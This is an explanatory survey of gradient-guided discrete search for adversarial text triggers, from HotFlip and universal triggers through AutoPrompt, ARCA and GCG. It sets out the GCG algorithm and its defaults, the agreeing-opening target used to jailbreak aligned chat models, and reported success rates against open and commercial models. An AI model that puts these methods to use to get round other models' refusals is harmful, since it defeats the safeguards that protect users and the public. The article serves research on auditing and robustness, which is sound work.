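# Greedy discrete search for adversarial text triggers, and how promoting an item differs from jailbreaking a model

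## What it means to search for a text trigger

A text trigger is a short string that makes a chosen output more likely when inserted in a language model's input. Some triggers are ordinary words, and others are word fragments that mean nothing to people. Since about 2018, researchers have written programs to find triggers. Such a program makes a small change to the text, checks whether the chosen output has become more likely, keeps the change if it has, and repeats. This is called discrete optimisation, "discrete" because text is made of separate units with nothing in between.

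Security researchers run these searches to find out how easily someone could manipulate a model, but the same programs have other uses. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) looked for rare failures that a developer would want to know about before release, such as French prompts that a model continues in English. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents an open-source toolbox of search methods and compares fourteen of them. It mentions two further uses, studying what models have memorised and recovering the prompt that produced an image.

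### Tokens, likelihood and loss

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is the numbered list of all the tokens the model can handle. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token.

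A search needs a numerical measure of how close the model is to producing the wanted text, called the target string. The probability of the target string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the earlier target tokens. Suppose the input is a request to compare two kettles, and the target string is "Kettle B first", which the tokeniser splits into three tokens. If the model gives "Kettle" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of the reply, "B" 0.2 after "Kettle", and "first" 0.1 after "Kettle B", the whole string has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

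Search programs work with the logarithm of this number, the log-likelihood, because a product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, while a sum of logarithms does not. Putting a minus sign in front gives the loss, which the search tries to make small. For an input $x$ and a target string with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, define a loss that amounts to

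$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

In the kettle example the three terms are 0.693, 1.609 and 2.303, and the loss is 4.61. If a trigger raised the probability of "B" from 0.2 to 0.6 and left the other two probabilities unchanged, the string would have probability 0.03 and the loss would drop to 3.51.

Jones and colleagues point out that greedy decoding is sure to produce the target string once its probability is at least 0.5, which corresponds to a loss of at most 0.69. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors, so each target token must have at least half of the probability at its position, and no other token can have more. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A token with probability 0.1 is still chosen if every other token has less, and Jones and colleagues often saw the model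 produce the target at probabilities far below 0.5.

The loss also takes little compute to evaluate. One run of the model over the input with the target string attached gives the probabilities at all the target positions. Scoring a complete reply would take much more compute because the model would first have to generate it token by token, as *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains. Researchers therefore usually search for triggers that produce a short target string, often just the opening of the reply, and rely on the model to continue from there.

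### The general problem

Ben-Tov and Sharif put the search for a trigger into one formula, which covers nearly all the methods in the field:

$$t^* = \underset{t \in \mathcal{T}}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(p_i \oplus t \oplus s_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $t$ is a trial trigger, $t^*$ is the best one, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, and $\oplus$ joins text end to end. There are $N$ input templates, each with a prefix $p_i$ before the trigger, a suffix $s_i$ after it, and a target $y_i$. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the triggers the searcher will accept, for example all strings of at most twenty tokens, or only strings without unusual characters. The goal is to find the trigger in $\mathcal{T}$ with the smallest total loss over all the templates.

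In the kettle example, the trigger might come at the end of kettle B's description. The prefix is then the request, kettle A's description and the honest part of kettle B's description. The suffix is everything between the trigger and the model's reply.

The target can be a label instead of a string if the model is a classifier. Some search engines turn every query and document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. For these search engines, the target is an embedding, and the loss falls as the document's embedding gets closer to it. The loss can also include a term for the trigger itself, such as a penalty for text that isn't fluent.

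The suffix can matter a good deal. A chat application places special markers between turns, so a user's words never come directly before the model's reply, and the searcher cannot edit the markers. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of position by using ARCA, a search method from Jones and colleagues, to make models produce toxic words. On LLaMA, which had no alignment training, the search succeeded in 2% of cases when the trigger came before the user's question and in 61% when it came after. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that its developers had trained to avoid such output, position made little difference, with success rates of 6% and 8%.

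With one template ($N = 1$), the search produces a trigger for a single input, while with many templates it looks for a universal trigger that works on many different inputs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) defined universal triggers for text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They searched for triggers that minimised the average loss over a dataset, then tested them on examples not used in the search. This test is necessary because a trigger can work on the inputs used in the search but fail on others. Anyone who has a universal trigger can reuse it without running a new search for each input.

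### Why nobody can try every string

Suppose a trigger has 20 positions and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. There are then $32{,}000^{20}$ possible triggers, or about $10^{90}$. A computer that tested a billion triggers a second would need about $10^{81}$ seconds to test them all, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Testing every trigger would still be infeasible with only 1,000 permitted tokens, since there would be $10^{60}$ of them.

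Search programs look at neighbours instead. Starting from some string, the seed, they consider strings that differ from it in one position. There are 20 positions and 32,000 tokens to put in each, which makes about 640,000 single swaps. A greedy search keeps the best candidate it finds, takes it as the new starting point and goes round again. (It shares its name with greedy decoding because both take the best immediate option, but one is a way of looking for triggers and the other a way of producing replies.)

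Even 640,000 candidates are too many to test in each round, because each one requires a run of the model. At an assumed 1,000 runs a second, one round would take almost eleven minutes, and 500 rounds for a single trigger would take more than three and a half days. Jones and colleagues say that even testing every swap at a single position, which takes one model run for each token in the vocabulary, may require too much computation. Practical methods therefore test far fewer candidates, and much of the research since 2018 is about how to choose them. The best-known method for doing this is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), from 2023.

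Greedy search also has a weakness that a faster computer does not fix. It can get stuck at a string that no single swap improves, even though changing two tokens together would. Checking every double swap is impractical, since 20 positions give 190 pairs of positions and around 195 billion double swaps. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no trigger exists.

Ben-Tov and Sharif list three alternatives to discrete search for finding triggers: writing prompts by hand, having one language model propose inputs for another, and training a model specially to write them. Writing by hand takes a lot of labour, and training a model takes a lot of computing. A model that proposes inputs can only find strings that it would produce. Discrete search needs no training and can reach strings that no person or model would write.

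### Why gradient descent does not simply solve it

Most optimisation in machine learning uses gradient descent. The gradient of a loss shows, for each number in the input, whether raising that number slightly would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. The program moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. Pixels are brightness values, so changing one slightly still gives a valid image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives this continuity as the reason gradient methods apply directly to images.

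Tokens have no in-between values, and tokens with adjacent numbers, such as 4,000 and 4,001, may have nothing in common. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, notes that it is easy to measure how far an altered image is from the original, but unclear how to define the distance between two words or sentences. Trigger searches partly avoid the distance problem because they add text and leave the original words alone.

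A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a point in a high-dimensional space. A program can use gradients to compute which direction from that point lowers the loss. But the vocabulary occupies only a few scattered points in the space, so a step in that direction nearly always ends at a point that matches no token.

A one-dimensional example shows how following the gradient can fail. Let the loss at position $x$ be $(x-2)^2$, and let the only two tokens be at $x = 1$ and $x = 4$. The current token is at 1, where the loss is 1 and the gradient correctly shows that the loss falls to the right. The loss is lowest at 2, but no token is there, and the only token to the right is at 4, where the loss is 4. A program that followed the gradient to that token would increase the loss. The gradient is accurate near the current token but may not be further away, so a program can use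 it to pick candidate swaps but must still test each one on the model.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) notes that attacks on image models could consistently reduce accuracy to zero on almost all vision tasks, while attacks on text models had lagged behind. Carlini and colleagues found the same contrast in language models that accept images. They could easily steer these models by adjusting the image, but the text search methods available at the time mostly failed on aligned models. Those methods also failed in cases where the researchers had made sure that a suitable input existed, so the failures reflected weak search and did not show that the models were robust.

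### What the searcher can see

The possible search methods depend on access to the model. White-box access means access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and therefore to its gradients. Anyone has this access to a model whose weights are public. Black-box access means seeing only the model's outputs, as a customer of an online service does. NIST instead defines both terms by knowledge of the system. Its definition of white-box is stricter, requiring full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and it uses "gray-box" for everything between the two.

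Black-box services differ in how much of the model's output they reveal. Some return the probabilities of output tokens along with the text. If these cover the target string, the searcher can still compute the loss and detect small differences between candidates. If the service returns only text, the searcher has to judge the replies, for instance by counting how often kettle B comes first in ten runs. This count may be zero for most candidates, and then the searcher cannot tell which of them is closest to working. The literature does not always distinguish these cases. Ben-Tov and Sharif call a method black-box if it does not use gradients, though in their main comparison such methods still had access to the model's full output scores.

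A searcher without white-box access to the target model can find a trigger on a surrogate, a model to which they do have that access, and then try it on the target. Wallace and colleagues found that triggers often work on other models. One that they made with the 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. Such a trigger is called transferable, whereas a trigger that works on other inputs is called universal.

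Trigger search happens at inference time, after training is over. The searcher changes the input, leaves the model as it is, and has to discover which strings the model happens to respond to. In work on backdoors, "trigger" instead means a pattern that an attacker chooses in advance and makes the model react to by tampering with the training data or the model itself. Researchers also use discrete search defensively, to look for backdoors that someone else may have planted.

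### Two goals for one search

A model trained only on internet text follows instructions poorly and reproduces the abuse and bias in that text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good answers and on human judgements of which replies are better. Here, an aligned model is one trained this way to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. Zou and colleagues note that this is a narrow use of the word, which can also cover any effort to bring AI systems into line with human values.

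A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Promotion means making a model rank, score or recommend a chosen item higher than it otherwise would. The model is often an LLM ranker, a language model that takes a query and a list of items, such as products or documents, and returns the items in order of preference.

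## 2018 to early 2023: gradients as a guide to which word to swap

Researchers developed gradient-guided search before aligned chat models and LLM rankers were common. In 2018 they mostly studied classifiers, which sort text into a few categories, and looked for small edits that made a classifier choose the wrong one. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018, showed how to use the gradient to choose such edits. Later trigger searches built on it.

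### Estimating the effect of a swap

HotFlip estimates how much each possible swap would change the loss without running the model on any of the altered texts. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_{\text{new}}$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at the current token. The estimate is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot g,$$

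where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. This is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the loss as a straight slope.

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The loss rises as the first coordinate increases and falls as the second increases. The table gives the estimated change in loss for three candidate tokens, with invented figures for the true change.

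| Candidate | Embedding | Step from (1, 0) | Estimated change in loss | True change (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | −0.2 |
| B | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 − 1 = −1.0 | −0.9 |
| C | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | −1 + 0 = −1.0 | +0.4 |

A program that relied on the estimate would choose A and gain very little. B is the best swap, and C makes things worse even though its estimate equals B's. As in the one-dimensional example, the slope at the current token can't be assumed to stay the same further away. The estimate also grows with distance, so faraway tokens in the right direction rank high even though the estimate is least reliable for them.

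The estimates take little computation. One run of the model gives the loss, and one backward pass computes the gradient, or slope, of the loss at every position in the text. Each candidate then needs only a dot product. When the program compares candidates for a single position, it can leave out $e_{\text{old}} \cdot g$, which is the same for all of them.

Ebrahimi and colleagues originally swapped single characters. They looked for the swap that raised the loss most, because their loss was low when the classifier gave the correct label. Their formula uses one-hot vectors, which are lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the character, but it is equivalent to the embedding version above.

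HotFlip makes several edits using beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial results at each step, whereas greedy search keeps only one. It scores each sequence of edits by adding up the estimates. For a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, testing every single-character swap exactly would take about 14,000 model runs for each partial result. HotFlip estimates the effects of all these swaps with one run and one backward pass.

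HotFlip was tested on a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. By changing up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier choose the wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. Human readers' accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.5% on the original stories to 85.7% on the altered ones. Training the classifier on altered stories reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%.

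Whole words were much harder to swap, since replacing "good" with "bad" changes the meaning of a film review, so the classifier should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. Under these rules, they could fool a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

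### One trigger for many inputs

Wallace and colleagues avoided this restriction by adding words and leaving the original text alone. Their search for a universal trigger goes as follows:

1. Choose a length for the trigger and fill it with a neutral token, such as "the" repeated three times.
2. Attach the trigger to every input in a batch, for example a set of positive reviews. Compute the gradient of the loss at each trigger position and average it over the batch.
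3. At each position, rank the whole vocabulary by HotFlip's estimate and shortlist the best *k* tokens.
4. Go through the trigger from left to right. At each position, try the shortlisted tokens in every partial result kept so far, compute the actual loss on the batch, and keep the best few.
5. Repeat with further batches until the trigger settles.

The averaging in step 2 favours swaps that help on many inputs. Step 4 deals with the problem in the table above, because the program now uses the estimate only to choose which tokens to test, and uses the measured loss to choose which to keep. With a shortlist of 20 and five partial results, the program tests at most 100 triggers at each position.

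Wallace and colleagues also tried other seeds and repeated searches from random starting points. The searches ended at similar losses, which suggests that many different triggers work about equally well. Keeping several partial results during the search made little difference for classifiers but helped considerably with question-answering models.

Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a small step along the gradient and moving to the nearest token, but this converged more slowly. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two methods on positive film reviews, which its classifier labelled correctly 91% of the time. Triggers from the nearest-token method lowered this accuracy to 68%, and triggers from Wallace and colleagues' search lowered it to 9%. Drawing words at random and keeping those with the best measured loss lowered it to 11%, so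 the gradient added little in this test, which was easy because the program could use plainly negative words. The gap was wider when turning negative reviews positive, with accuracy at 20% for random words and 9% for the gradient search.

Wallace and colleagues made their sentiment test harder by banning sentiment words from the triggers. A three-word trigger at the start of each review still lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another lowered it on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

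They also attacked models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one negative word to the second sentence made one model label 99.4% of the "implies" pairs as contradictions. The word worked almost as well on a model that was not used in the search, lowering its accuracy on these pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%.

This happened because the models had learned a shortcut from their training data, where negative words appear mostly in contradictions. Wallace and colleagues confirmed this by skipping the search and adding the words most strongly associated with contradiction, which reduced one model's accuracy on "implies" pairs to below 4%. A trigger could not push the models toward "implies" in the same way, because they tended to choose that label when the two sentences shared many words, and a fixed trigger can't create that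 overlap for every pair.

The question-answering experiment comes closer to promotion. The models answered a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer in advance, placed it inside the trigger and searched for words to put around it. They wanted the model to select this answer for any paragraph and any question of a given type, such as "who" questions. They searched with 2,000 examples and measured success on others.

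With the triggers inserted, the model Wallace and colleagues had searched on gave the false answer to 48% of "who" questions and 32% of "why" questions. Inserting the false answer without the surrounding words worked for only 14% and 0.6%. They could replace the false answer with another one without a new search, which raised the success rate for "why" questions to 44.5%. The surrounding words seem to have marked whatever stood between them as the right kind of answer. When they reduced each question to its question word, the triggers worked for every "who", "when" and "where" question and for 96% of "why" questions.

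The "why" trigger also worked on three other models, with success rates between 14% and 50%. On the model with the highest rate, deleting some of the trigger's tokens raised success from 50% to 73%. Those tokens had helped only on the model used for the search, so the trigger had partly overfitted to it.

Wallace and colleagues wanted the language model GPT-2 to produce racist output whatever the user wrote. No single target string could follow naturally from every input, so they used about thirty racist sentences as targets and searched for a six-token trigger that made all of them more likely. They generated 100 texts from the trigger and labelled them by hand, which they acknowledge is subjective. They found explicitly racist statements in 63% of the texts. With the same trigger, the larger version of GPT-2 produced such statements 58% of the time. The trigger included the name of an ethnic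 group, but this name alone produced them in only 2% of texts. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse anything, so this was not a jailbreak in the later sense.

### A trigger that raises a grade

Schools and language-testing companies use models to mark essays. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, applied the search of Wallace and colleagues to three such models. For each of eight exam questions answered by high-school students, they searched for triggers of 3, 5, 10 and 20 words that would raise or lower the score of any essay. They compared these triggers to cheat codes, because any student could use one without access to the scoring model.

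The paper claims that as few as three words can change the scores of about 99% of essays. But in its detailed results, which cover five of the questions, three-word triggers raised the scores of between 41% and 100% of essays, depending on the model and the question, and twenty-word triggers raised between 61% and 100%. These figures count any increase, however small, though one three-word trigger raised scores on one question by an average of half the scale. Triggers found on one question often worked on others.

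Singla and colleagues also asked two experienced examiners to compare 50 of the altered essays with the originals. The examiners thought the extra words should lower the score slightly. The models were evidently responding to something other than quality, and Singla and colleagues traced part of this to the models' training data. Some of the trigger words were rare there and appeared only in essays with a few particular scores, so the models learned to associate the words with those scores.

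The essay-scoring models had no refusals to overcome. Their normal task was to score text, and the search looked for text that raised the score. The writer of the essay stood to gain from a higher score, much as a seller stands to gain from the product description they write. From 2023, researchers tried similar searches on language models that grade or rank text.

### Finding out what a model knows

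*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used trigger search for a different purpose, to test which facts masked language models contain. These models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, fill in a blank in a text. A model that correctly completes "Paris is the capital of ___" presumably contains that fact, but a wrong answer may only mean that the sentence was badly worded for that model. *AutoPrompt* therefore used the search to find the wording instead of writing it by hand. For each type of fact, the input consisted of a subject, five or seven trigger tokens and a blank, and the search looked for the tokens that made the correct answers most likely.

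AutoPrompt made several changes to the algorithm. The search starts with a row of the special tokens that mark a blank. In each round, the program uses one batch of examples to shortlist replacements for a trigger token and a different batch to test them exactly, so a token has to do well on examples that weren't used to shortlist it. The program carries only the best trigger into the next round. After every round, it also checks the trigger on a further set of examples, and at the end it returns the trigger that did best on that set, which may not be the last one.

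Some tasks have no single correct word for the blank, such as sentiment classification, where many words could complete a positive review. For these tasks, Shin and colleagues first used a small classifier to pick out words associated with each label, then added up the probabilities of each label's words.

On a standard test covering 41 types of fact, BERT's first guess was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt's triggers, compared with 31.1% with handwritten prompts and 34.1% with the best earlier method that used one prompt for each type of fact. The effect varied widely by type of fact. Accuracy rose from under 1% to 55% for the type of music an artist plays, but fell from 74% to 40% for the country a city is the capital of. In sentiment classification, RoBERTa's accuracy was 91.4% with a trigger and 85.2% with a handwritten prompt.

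Shin and colleagues regarded such results as a lower bound on what a model knows, since a better prompt might reveal more. To keep the triggers from giving away answers, they excluded proper nouns and the answers in the training data. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, questioned the lower-bound claim. They found that the facts used for the search contain regularities that help predict the test facts, and that all the existing prompt-search methods could exploit them. For instance, if most of the musicians in the training facts played jazz, a trigger that simply made "jazz" more likely would improve the score without drawing out any knowledge of a particular musician. Shin and colleagues had also reported that when one label was much more common than the others, the search often just made that label more likely. They called AutoPrompt "sometimes brittle" because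 of its greedy search.

### Searching for the prompt and the output together

AutoPrompt and the universal triggers both needed target answers or texts chosen in advance. Someone checking a model before release may know only what kind of failure to look for. Jones and colleagues designed ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent), published in March 2023, for this situation. The program changes both the prompt $x$ and the output $o$ to make this sum as large as possible:

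$$\phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

The score $\phi$ measures how well the prompt and output fit the failure, and might be high when the prompt is French and the output is English. The second term, the log-likelihood of the output given the prompt, steers the search towards outputs that the model would produce, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The program improves one token at a time, going through the prompt and the output in turn.

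HotFlip's estimate fails when the token being replaced is in the output. The gradient at an output token shows how that token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, but not how likely the token itself is. Suppose the output is "red kettle" and the program is replacing "kettle". No tokens follow, so the gradient of the log-likelihood there is zero, and the estimate is the same for a plausible word as for an absurd one. But running the language model once on the prompt and "red" gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary as the next word. ARCA therefore calculates the new token's own probability exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest.

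ARCA also averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, whereas earlier methods used only the gradient at the current token. In the two-dimensional example, this would mean averaging the slope at several points instead of measuring it only at (1, 0). Jones and colleagues suggested that the average gives a better estimate of the loss across the whole vocabulary. As in AutoPrompt, the program then computes the exact loss for the highest-ranked tokens and keeps the best one.

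To measure the effect of averaging, they fixed the output in advance, so that the exact term made no difference. They took toxic phrases of one to three tokens from online comments and searched for prompts that made GPT-2 produce them. Some phrases may be impossible to produce, so they also calculated success rates using only phrases that at least one search had produced. On this measure, ARCA succeeded in 58% of cases for three-token phrases and AutoPrompt in 29%. Without this adjustment, every method succeeded less than half the time at that length.

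ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt was larger when the search could also choose the output. Jones and colleagues searched for a harmless prompt that led to any toxic output. ARCA found such pairs reliably, and AutoPrompt never did. They had first tried including a neural toxicity detector in $\phi$, but the search found text that fooled the detector without being toxic, so they switched to a simpler score that rates each word separately. The same problem can arise whenever a search optimizes a model's score.

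They also took 100 prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic phrases and tried them on a version of GPT-3, a larger model. Half of them led to the same first token, and 20% led to a toxic output.

### What researchers believed by early 2023

By then researchers were using gradient-guided search to attack models, explain them, draw out their knowledge and audit them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, includes HotFlip because it shows what would break a prediction. Jones and colleagues described ARCA as an addition to existing auditing tools. They acknowledged that attackers could misuse it but thought its value to developers outweighed this risk. The problems they left open included certifying that a model is free of a failure, working with black-box access, finding more natural prompts and developing better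 search algorithms.

Chat models that refuse requests were harder to attack. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues reported tests of ARCA and an older method that searches over probabilities for each token. Each method could change up to 30 tokens to make a model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. With the trigger after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2 and 8% on the aligned model Vicuna. They did not rerun HotFlip or the universal-trigger search because ARCA generalises and outperforms both.

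They concluded that alignment training was an effective defence against the text attacks of the time. They did not take this as proof of robustness, because the searches behind those attacks were weak. They conjectured that a better search might work as well on text as their altered images had. A month later, Zou and colleagues published GCG, which produced the exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

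## 2023: greedy coordinate gradient and jailbreaks of aligned models

GCG stands for greedy coordinate gradient, where a coordinate is one position in the trigger. It combines HotFlip's gradient estimate, AutoPrompt's exact tests of a shortlist, and a type of target string that people already used when writing jailbreaks by hand. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that these parts already existed in similar forms and attribute the gain to combining them. The trigger comes directly after the user's request, which stays unchanged.

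### The algorithm

With the published defaults, a run of GCG goes as follows:

1. Start from a meaningless seed of 20 tokens, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. Run the model on the input with the target string attached, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each trigger position.
3. At every position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
4. Draw 512 single swaps at random. For each one, pick a position, then a token from that position's shortlist.
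5. Compute the exact loss of each of the 512 resulting triggers.
6. Keep the one with the lowest loss and return to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds.

The gradient in step 2 gives HotFlip's estimate for every single-token swap. For a 20-token trigger and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that covers all 640,000 neighbours of the current trigger.

The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 of these neighbours, or 0.8%. The batch of 512 covers at most 0.08% of all the neighbours. A full run of 500 rounds makes 256,000 exact tests, fewer than an exhaustive search would need for its first round. At the assumed speed of 1,000 model runs a second, these tests would take a little over four minutes, compared with more than three and a half days for 500 exhaustive rounds.

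Step 6 compares the 512 new triggers only with each other, so the one it selects can have a higher loss than the trigger it replaces. This may let the search leave a string that no single swap improves. It also means the last trigger may not be the best, and in their transfer experiments Zou and colleagues kept the trigger with the lowest loss.

### One change from AutoPrompt

In each round, AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect, but they do not explain why it has that effect.

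One likely reason is that useful swaps may be available at only a few positions at any time. Suppose only two of the 20 positions have useful swaps, and each has ten among its 256 shortlisted tokens. If AutoPrompt chose positions at random, it would pick one of these two in a tenth of its rounds. GCG's 512 draws would include at least one of the 20 useful swaps in about 86% of rounds.

To compare the methods, Zou and colleagues created AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. They tested the first 100 of each on two chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. An attack succeeded if the model output the exact string or made a reasonable attempt to comply with the request. They also used 25 requests to search for a universal trigger, then tested it on 100 others.

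| Test | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | Vicuna | 25% | 88% |
| Exact harmful string | Llama-2 | 3% | 57% |
| One trigger per request | Vicuna | 95% | 99% |
| One trigger per request | Llama-2 | 45% | 56% |
| Universal trigger, new requests | Vicuna | 98% | 98% |
| Universal trigger, new requests | Llama-2 | 35% | 84% |

The change made little difference for harmful requests to Vicuna, where AutoPrompt already succeeded almost every time. It helped more with eliciting exact strings and with attacking Llama-2, which its developer had trained more thoroughly for safety. These results supported Carlini and colleagues' conjecture about stronger searches.

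To find a universal trigger, GCG sums the gradients and losses over several requests. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the trigger worked on all the earlier ones. The search can also sum losses over several models. Combining their gradients is simple if the models share a tokeniser, because each gradient entry then refers to the same token in every model.

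### The agreeing opening

Zou and colleagues give two reasons not to use the full forbidden answer as the search's target string. Many different answers would satisfy the request, and the model may assign a higher probability to others than to the one the searcher wrote. A full answer would also fit only one request, which rules out a universal trigger.

The target is instead an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request. For a harmless request to write a limerick about kettles, the target would be "Sure, here is a limerick about kettles". The loss covers only these words, and the search relies on the model to continue with the limerick.

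Restating the request in the target keeps the model on the subject. If the target were only the word "Sure", the search could find a trigger that asks for a joke instead. The model would agree to tell one, so the loss would be low even though the original request would go unanswered.

Even with the restatement, low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer. *PrisonBreak* (2024) describes replies that agree and then refuse, and others that keep repeating the opening. Its attack alters the model's weights rather than the input, but it attributes these failures to the same kind of objective, which covers only the agreeing words. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar with text triggers on Gemma-7b. The searches soon made the target string probable, but the model often refused immediately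 after it. This happened only when the input began with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that asked for safe behaviour.

### Deciding whether a jailbreak worked

Researchers have to judge the reply itself, and their method affects the result. A common early method was to look for refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, lists 29 such phrases and counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of them. This rule can count nonsense as a success, and it counts a harmful answer as a failure if the answer happens to include the word "illegal".

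Researchers now usually ask another language model, called a judge, whether the reply is harmful. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GCG on two small models and scored the replies both with a judge and by checking for refusal phrases. GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% when measured by refusal phrases and 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge. On Llama-3.2-1B the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

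Automated judges also make mistakes. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the reply was both harmful and relevant to the request. The most accurate judge matched their labels 92% of the time and missed 18% of the harmful replies. LlamaGuard-7B matched 77% of the labels and missed 52% of the harmful replies.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a hand check of 500 replies from Qwen2.5-3B. The replies came from trying very many variations of each request, not from trigger search. Of the replies flagged by one judge, Granite, 14% were harmful, compared with 79% for the judge from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. But Granite caught 85% of the harmful replies that at least one of the two judges flagged, while HarmBench's judge caught 30%. Two papers that use different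 judges can therefore report very different success rates for the same replies.

A harmful and relevant reply may still be of little use. Zou and colleagues note that models differ in their ability to give, for example, correct instructions, so they counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

Zou and colleagues also tried their triggers on commercial models whose weights they could not see. They ran two searches on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third that added two versions of Guanaco, another open model. Each search used 25 harmful requests. They then tested the triggers on 388 others, with these success rates in per cent:

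| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and an instruction to open in agreement | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna triggers | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco trigger | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of several triggers works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

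The last row contains the figures people usually quote, but it allows several attempts at each request. For PaLM-2, whose replies varied between runs, Zou and colleagues also checked eight replies and counted a success if any complied. No single trigger worked on more than half of the requests for GPT-4, either version of Claude or PaLM-2.

Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which Zou and colleagues suggest as a reason for the higher success rates on OpenAI's models. A long search could also reduce transfer. In the run with four models, the loss fell throughout, quickly at first and then slowly, but success on the commercial models rose in the first half and declined in the second. The later swaps seem to have overfitted to the surrogate models, as Wallace and colleagues' "why" trigger had.

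Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication. The results in the table therefore apply to particular models in mid-2023, and later tests of the same services may reflect new safeguards.

### How universal were the triggers?

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested trigger transfer on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They reran GCG with its default trigger length, shortlist and batch size on the same three combinations of models as Zou and colleagues. For each combination, they made three triggers from 25 AdvBench requests, allowing up to 24 hours per search. They chose the requests from a curated subset because many in the full set are nearly the same. They measured how much each trigger increased harmful replies,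 counting any decrease as zero.

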